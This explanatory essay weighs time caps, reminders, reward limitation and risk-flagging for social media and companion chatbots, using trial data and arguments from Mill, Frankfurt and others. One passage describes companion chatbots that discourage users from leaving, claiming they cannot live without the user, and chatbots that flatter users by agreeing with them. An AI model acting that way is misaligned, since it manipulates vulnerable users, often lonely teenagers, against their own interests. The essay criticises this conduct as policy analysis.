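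No study appears to have directly tested whether break reminders reduce chatbot use. The closest evidence comes from TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which reduced teenagers' use by only about 1.4%, even though it required a passcode.

The intervals between reminders are a more basic problem. In a survey of 404 regular companion users in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. Someone who talks to a companion for 50 minutes six times a day spends five hours on it but would never trigger a two-hour or three-hour reminder if breaks between sessions reset the clock. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their use changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length. The Chinese study of short-video users found the reverse, with the number of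 sessions being a poor indicator, so a good warning sign for one product may be useless for another. For companion chatbots, a reminder based on the number of visits, or on a sharp rise in use over a month, would probably reach more of the people at risk of dependence.

### When a cap cuts off someone who needs help

A hard two-hour cap could cut off a lonely 16-year-old at eleven at night, just as she has started telling a chatbot about a problem she has kept from everyone else. On a video app, the same cap would only stop her from watching another clip. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companions, quotes a user who had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. Such a reaction is good evidence of dependence, but also a reason not to impose a cap on that person suddenly.

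An alternative to limiting the user's time is reward limitation, which here means making the chatbot less likely to build attachment. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that users may lose little from this. People found the colder versions just as helpful as the warm ones and liked them more as the weeks passed. Removing the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations looks less promising, since it made little difference to most of the results.

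But making a chatbot too cold could remove what lonely people value. Research described in Stanford Social Innovation Review, also involving De Freitas, found that companions reduce loneliness largely by making people feel heard, and that a friendly and caring chatbot does this better than a general assistant. Kirk and colleagues also found that 16% of people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

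It should be possible to keep chatbots kind without letting them pressure users to stay. The girl may benefit from a sympathetic reply at eleven, but she is unlikely to benefit from being told at midnight that the chatbot can't live without her. Banning chatbots from discouraging goodbyes, which the chatbot clause of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act might support, would take away little that users enjoy. A chatbot's tendency to agree with users is harder to regulate, because whether a reply is supportive or merely flattering depends on what the user has said.

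A user who reaches a time limit may also need help from a person. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to refer users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A hard cap should do the same before it closes a conversation, and should let users finish if they are in danger. From July 2027, operators must report the number of crisis referrals to the state each year, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Those figures will show how often chatbots displayed a helpline number, but researchers would have to follow up with users to find out whether they called it and got help.

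## What limits cost users, and whether to target them

Every limit described so far also affects people who were in no difficulty. The limits differ in how much they take from those people and in who can give it back:

| Limit | What it takes away | From whom | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 rule | Online play beyond three hours in an ordinary week | All minors | Nobody, lawfully |
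| Virginia's law | Time beyond an hour a day on each service | Under-16s | A parent |
| British slots rule | Stakes above £5, or £2 for young adults | Anyone who would bet more | Nobody |
| Norway's loss cap | Losses above 20,000 kroner a month | A few heavy losers | Nobody |
| End of TikTok Lite's rewards | Points for watching | All users of the app in the EU | Nobody |
| Off switch in the proposed Digital Fairness Act | Autoplay and similar features | Adults who use the switch | The same adults |
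| American trial | Time beyond a chosen limit | Adults who set one | The same adults, by the next day |

A gambler who wants to stake £10 on a spin can still play for £5, but a 15-year-old in China who has played online games on Friday, Saturday and Sunday normally can't play again until the following Friday.

People who use a platform less can lose information as well as enjoyment. Pearce, in *You need to pay better attention*, summarises *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), a trial in which people deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They became happier and spent more time with friends and family, but knew less about the news.

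### One cap for three kinds of user

Suppose that a user would ideally spend *a* minutes a day on an app, and that self-control problems add another *g* minutes. Her loss is half the squared distance between her actual use and her ideal, whether she uses the app too much or too little:

loss = ½ × (use − a)²

The loss grows with the square of the overshoot, so someone who overshoots by 100 minutes loses 400 times as much as someone who overshoots by 5. The model that Allcott and colleagues fitted to their trial treats overuse the same way. By their estimates, the first person's loss of 5,000 would be worth about $3.72 a day, and the second person's loss of 12.5 about a cent.

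A hard cap of 60 minutes then has these effects on three invented users:

| User | a | g | Loss without the cap | Loss with the cap | Gain from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 60 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Compulsive | 60 | 100 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Gains much from the app | 150 | 5 | 12.5 | 4,050 | −4,037.5 |

The third user might be a housebound man who keeps up with his friends through the app. The cap harms him nearly as much as it helps the compulsive user.

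Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add more than 100 minutes a day for 13% of their participants. If 13% of an app's users are compulsive and a share x are like the housebound man, the average gain from the cap is

0.13 × 5,000 + (0.87 − x) × 12.5 − x × 4,037.5

This reaches zero when x is about 16%. Above that, the cap does more harm than good.

The 16% threshold depends on treating a missed minute as just as bad as an unwanted one. That may overstate the harm of the cap, since the housebound man could telephone a friend instead. If a missed minute is only half as bad as an unwanted one, the threshold rises to about 33%.

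The level of the cap matters more. With a 120-minute cap, the compulsive user still gains 3,200, or 64% of the benefit, and the housebound man loses only 437.5. If 13% of users are compulsive, this cap does more good than harm whatever the mix of the other two groups. But a real app would also have users whose ideal usage is much higher, and someone who would ideally spend four hours a day on it would lose about 7,200.

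### Who sets the limit, and what it limits

The next table shows each group's average gain under five limits, for a population of 67% casual users, 13% compulsive users and 20% who gain a lot.

| Limit | Casual | Compulsive | Gain much | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap of 60 minutes | 12.5 | 5,000 | −4,037.5 | −149 |
| Hard cap of 120 minutes | 0 | 3,200 | −437.5 | 329 |
| Cap that users set themselves | 0 | 1,600 | 0 | 208 |
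| Cap of 60 minutes that parents can lift | 12.5 | 3,500 | −807.5 | 302 |
| Reward limitation | −111 | 3,630 | −291 | 340 |

Under the self-set cap, half of the compulsive users set a limit of 60 minutes and nobody else sets one. The limit removes 40 of their 100 unwanted minutes, which is about the same share of the chosen cut that limits achieved in the American trial. Each person who sets the cap still gains 3,200, because the first minutes it removes are the most harmful. Nobody loses, but the compulsive users who don't set a limit get no help.

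The parental version assumes that parents lift the cap for 80% of the children who benefit a lot and for 30% of the compulsive ones. It works because parents can mostly tell the two groups apart. If they lifted the cap for half of each group at random, every figure in the first row would halve, and the average would still be negative.

Reward limitation here halves everyone's overrun, for instance by switching off autoplay, but makes the app slightly less enjoyable, so each user loses 2 units per wanted minute. It spreads a small loss over many people, whereas the 60-minute cap imposes a large loss on a few. Its ranking depends entirely on the size of the loss per wanted minute. If that loss is 5 units, the average gain falls to about 106, and the self-set cap does better.

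The table also flatters the imposed caps by assuming that everyone obeys them. Many Chinese minors didn't.

### Flagging people at risk

A company could avoid most of these losses by limiting use only for the people who need it, if it could identify them. Suppose 500 of 10,000 users are at risk, and an algorithm flags 80% of them (400 people) but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,500 (950 people). Only about 30% of the 1,350 flagged users are at risk, and the algorithm misses 100 who are. Most of the flags are wrong because users who aren't at risk outnumber those who are by 19 to 1.

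A stricter algorithm might detect only 40% of those at risk but wrongly flag only 1% of the others. About 68% of the flags would then be correct, but 300 at-risk people would get no help.

The harm done by a wrong flag depends on who is flagged. If the company caps all 1,350 flagged users at 60 minutes, the 400 compulsive users gain 2 million units in total. Casual users flagged by mistake hardly notice the cap, but if more than about half of the 950 wrongly flagged users are like the housebound man, it does net harm. This is a real risk because his total use is 155 minutes a day and the compulsive user's is 160, so an algorithm that relies mainly on time spent would flag both.

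The company could instead offer flagged users a limit they set themselves. If half of the 400 accept and cut their overrun by 40%, they gain 640,000 units, about a third of what the hard cap gives them. Someone flagged by mistake loses a few seconds. An algorithm too inaccurate to justify imposing a cap may therefore be accurate enough for choosing whom to offer a voluntary limit.

Mbioh argues for identifying people at risk early, alongside rules on design. A doctor or school counsellor could do some of the identifying with better evidence than a viewing log, because they can ask why someone is online at two in the morning. But they would reach far fewer people than a system that uses viewing logs.

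### Monitoring, stigma and age checks

A platform has to monitor all 10,000 users to flag 1,350 of them. A score that identifies users who can't stop would also help anyone who wanted to keep them watching. A rule that requires risk scores should therefore forbid companies to use them for ranking or advertising.

Telling people that they are at risk can also make them feel less in control, as talk of addiction did in Anderson and Wood's experiment. To avoid labelling users, the system can report a fact ("You watched past midnight on nine nights this month") and offer a limit. Users who are happy with their viewing can ignore the message.

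One advantage of an age limit is that it doesn't label individual users as vulnerable. But it misses vulnerable adults, and it depends on age checks that tend to be either intrusive or easy to evade. Bhargava and Velasquez, in *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, describe minimum ages on social media as almost entirely ineffective because children can enter a different age when they sign up.

### Mill on drink and dangerous bridges

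John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic objection to restricting adults for their own benefit. Mill argues that society may use force to prevent harm to others, but that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant".

He applies the principle to alcohol. He argues that limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation would inconvenience everyone because some people would abuse easy access, and would treat working people as children. The housebound man could make the same complaint about a 60-minute cap.

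Mill calls alcohol dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil", and thinks it justifies restrictions and guarantees that would otherwise infringe liberty. It doesn't justify banning the dealers, though, because people who drink without harming themselves need them too. A platform that earns money from every extra minute of use has a similar interest.

Mill also gives the example of someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may pull them back, since they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn them and let them decide, unless they are a child, delirious, or in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents reflection.

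The woman who is still watching clips at eleven at night may be in such a state. But chess and novels absorb people too, so a government that read the exception loosely could restrict almost any pastime. The exception fits a short interruption better than a hard cap, because a six-second wait gives her a chance to think and then lets her continue, while a hard cap stops her even if she has thought about it and wants to go on.

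Mill would probably have been wary of risk scores. He accepts special restrictions on an individual drinker, but only after a conviction for violence while drunk. He also warns that governments can abuse prevention more easily than punishment, because almost any freedom makes some kind of wrongdoing easier.

Cass Sunstein objects in The New York Review of Books that outsiders may know the risks better than the person choosing, because people are often unrealistically optimistic. This objection applies well to smoking but less well to screen time, since participants in the American trial predicted their own use fairly accurately. And even an outsider who knows the average risk doesn't know how much time a particular user would ideally spend on the app.

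The same problem weakens the case for what Sunstein calls coercive paternalism. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he names Sarah Conly among its defenders and writes that even people who prefer gentle measures might support a mandate if the evidence is strong enough, with seat belts as one example. Hardly anyone is better off without a seat belt, so one rule suits nearly everyone, but people's ideal amounts of social media differ much more.

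### Large benefits at little cost

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, propose a test meant to appeal to both sides of the debate over paternalism. Under "asymmetric paternalism", a government should look for rules that greatly benefit people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to everyone else.

In the example above, the 60-minute cap fails this test because the housebound man loses almost as much as the compulsive user gains. The self-set cap passes. TikTok's dismissible prompt harms contented users very little, but it doesn't help other users much.

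Korobkin (2009), in *Libertarian Welfarism*, explains why uniform rules tend to fail. A law that requires airbags covers every car, including those of buyers who would have been better off spending the money on a trip. A car factory can't easily tailor airbags to each buyer, but an app can set different limits for different people.

Making it easier to leave a platform should pass the test comfortably, because it would take nothing from people who want to stay. When Bhargava and Velasquez wrote, someone who wanted to deactivate a Facebook account had to find the right option among thirteen, look at photographs of five friends who would supposedly miss her, and choose one of ten reasons for leaving. Deleting the account took another 30 days, and logging in by accident during that time cancelled the deletion.

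Ofcom's *Understanding Online Choices, Preferences, and Welfare* (2024), a discussion paper from Britain's communications regulator, warns that even optional tools add friction and can cause annoyance and choice overload. For someone who opens an app 20 times a day, a six-second wait adds up to two minutes. The paper suggests that such tools are more likely to be worthwhile if the company profits from keeping people online and users regret the time they spend, especially if users also adopt the tools when offered. All three conditions held in the American trial.

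Critics also worry that mild rules will lead to harsher ones. Cato Unbound describes academic proposals for this kind of paternalism as ranging from mild to "downright intrusive". China tightened its cap within two years, but the cap was compulsory from the start, so it doesn't show that optional limits tend to become compulsory.

### What companies owe their users

Bhargava and Velasquez approach the problem from the company's side. They argue that addicting people to social media is wrong for three reasons:

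- **Harm.** Addiction damages things that everyone needs for a life with dignity, such as health, relationships and the ability to direct one's own life.
- **Insult.** The user supplies the data that the algorithm uses to make the feed more addictive for her. Paternalism implies that she doesn't know what is good for her, but at least it takes her good into account. A company that turns her own data against her treats her interests as if they didn't matter.
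- **Exploitation.** The company profits from her craving. She also can't avoid the cues that revive it. A former gambler can stay away from casinos, but someone recovering from a social media addiction still needs a phone or computer for work.

The harm argument relies heavily on studies linking addiction to depression and similar problems. Bhargava and Velasquez acknowledge that many of these studies can't separate cause from effect, but they cite some experiments that support the argument. The American trial of time limits, which covered ordinary users, found no significant effect on depression. The harm argument is therefore more convincing for the small group with a serious problem than for everyone who scrolls too long.

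They also respond to the objection that the benefits of social media may outweigh its harms, arguing that people could have most of the benefits without the addictive features. Messaging a cousin, for example, doesn't require infinite scroll. This argument is weaker for personalisation, which produces some of the enjoyment as well as some of the overuse, judging by the TikTok experiment described earlier.

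If Bhargava and Velasquez are right, the company is the wrongdoer, and a remedy should change what it does, as reward limitation does. A consumption cap restricts the user, whom the company has wronged, and leaves the feed as it was unless the cap also pushes the company to redesign its product, as in Ichihashi and Kim's model. Bhargava and Velasquez suggest that companies leave addictive features off unless users opt in, and tell users when an algorithm may make the product more addictive.

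### Do caps restore autonomy?

The Integrity Institute argues for hard limits that people set for themselves, and compares them to going to a casino with a fixed sum in cash and no bank card. In its view, such limits give users back control. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* helps to work out when they do.

Course notes from Pomona College explain Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires and second-order volitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another clip. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict, who takes a drug but wants a different desire to move him. He has no free will in this respect because he doesn't have the will he wants. A willing addict is delighted with his craving, and a "wanton"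 has no second-order volitions.

The woman who sets a limit at breakfast resembles a mild version of the unwilling addict. When the app closes at ten o'clock, she stops watching, as she had wanted herself to, but she would still rather watch another clip. She would have the will she wants only if that desire faded, and the limits in the American trial showed little sign of causing that. Still, she set the limit herself, so it is reasonable to say that it gives her more control over her evenings.

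The Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want* cautions that addicts also have moments of resolve. An alcoholic may pour the drink away and later drink again. Similarly, someone who deletes an app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Tuesday hasn't gained much autonomy. Most people in the trial kept their limits for weeks, which is better evidence of autonomy.

Now suppose a government imposes the same cap on a woman who also wants to stop at ten but never asked for help. Her evening goes as she wanted, but somebody else decided it. Frankfurt says a person can feel a lack of freedom when she realises that her will matches her wishes only by "happy chance". The cap may serve her interests and she may be grateful for it, but it restores less autonomy than one she chose. The government could give her more autonomy by offering the limit first.

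The housebound man wants to use the app and, on reflection, endorses that desire. A cap overrides both the desire and his endorsement of it, so it can't be restoring his autonomy.

A willing addict is a harder case, because he would keep using the app even if he came to dislike it. Scanlon explains that on Frankfurt's account such an addict acts freely but lacks free will, since he only happens to approve of the desire that moves him. A cap would remove the option without giving him the power to choose that he lacks. A regulator would also struggle to tell him from the housebound man, because both use the app heavily and say they are content.

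Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, argues that contentment isn't enough for freedom and that it matters how a person came to be content. If someone wants nothing else because of years of watching personalised clips, their approval of the habit is little evidence that they are free. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, proposes two conditions for autonomy that don't depend on satisfaction. People must be able to act for good reasons, and those reasons must fit their commitments and life plans. Graff thinks social media algorithms are likely to undermine both. The housebound man seems to meet both conditions, since he values his friends and uses the app to see them.

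A regulator could misuse these arguments to dismiss anyone's contentment as a product of the feed. It would be fairer to let people try the alternative and then ask them which they prefer. In the Facebook trial that Pearce summarises, people still used the site much less after the four weeks. Some may have discovered that they preferred using it less, but a weakened habit could also explain the result.

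Many users probably have no firm view about how long they want to scroll, so a cap would not restore their autonomy. But a prompt to choose a time limit might lead them to form a view.

### Children

Most of these objections to paternalism assume the user is an adult. In *On Liberty*, Mill reserves "perfect freedom" in matters that concern only oneself for people of full age with ordinary understanding. Frankfurt counts young children among the wantons. Bhargava and Velasquez add that children lack full moral agency and are especially susceptible to addiction, yet face few barriers to going online.

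This makes it easier to justify restricting children, but they still lose something when they are restricted. A 15-year-old who spends 150 minutes a day editing and posting videos loses as much from a 60-minute cap as the housebound man does. Bhargava and Velasquez also point out that staying off the internet significantly disadvantages children.

A child's ideal is also harder to determine. For an adult, *a* is what she would choose on reflection. A ten-year-old may have no settled preference, so an adult has to estimate what would be good for her, and partly what she will later be glad of. Parents know their child better than a government does, though some are absent and some overuse the same apps themselves.

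The Prindle Institute objects that limits like China's make the state the steward of people's interests, and says they tend toward totalitarianism. The objection is stronger in China, where parents have no legal say, than in Virginia, where a parent can lift the limit.

For young children, a sensible arrangement would be to remove the features that prolong sessions and let parents decide on time. Children lose least if the removed features add little that they value, so streaks are a better candidate for removal than a search function. Older teenagers need practice in setting their own limits as well as protection. Under Virginia's law, a girl whose parents never changed the limit would go from one hour a day to unlimited use on her sixteenth birthday, without ever having set a limit herself. The Danish teenagers who had to choose a time for each session got that practice and used social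 media less, although the trial was too short to show whether this would last once the app stopped prompting them.
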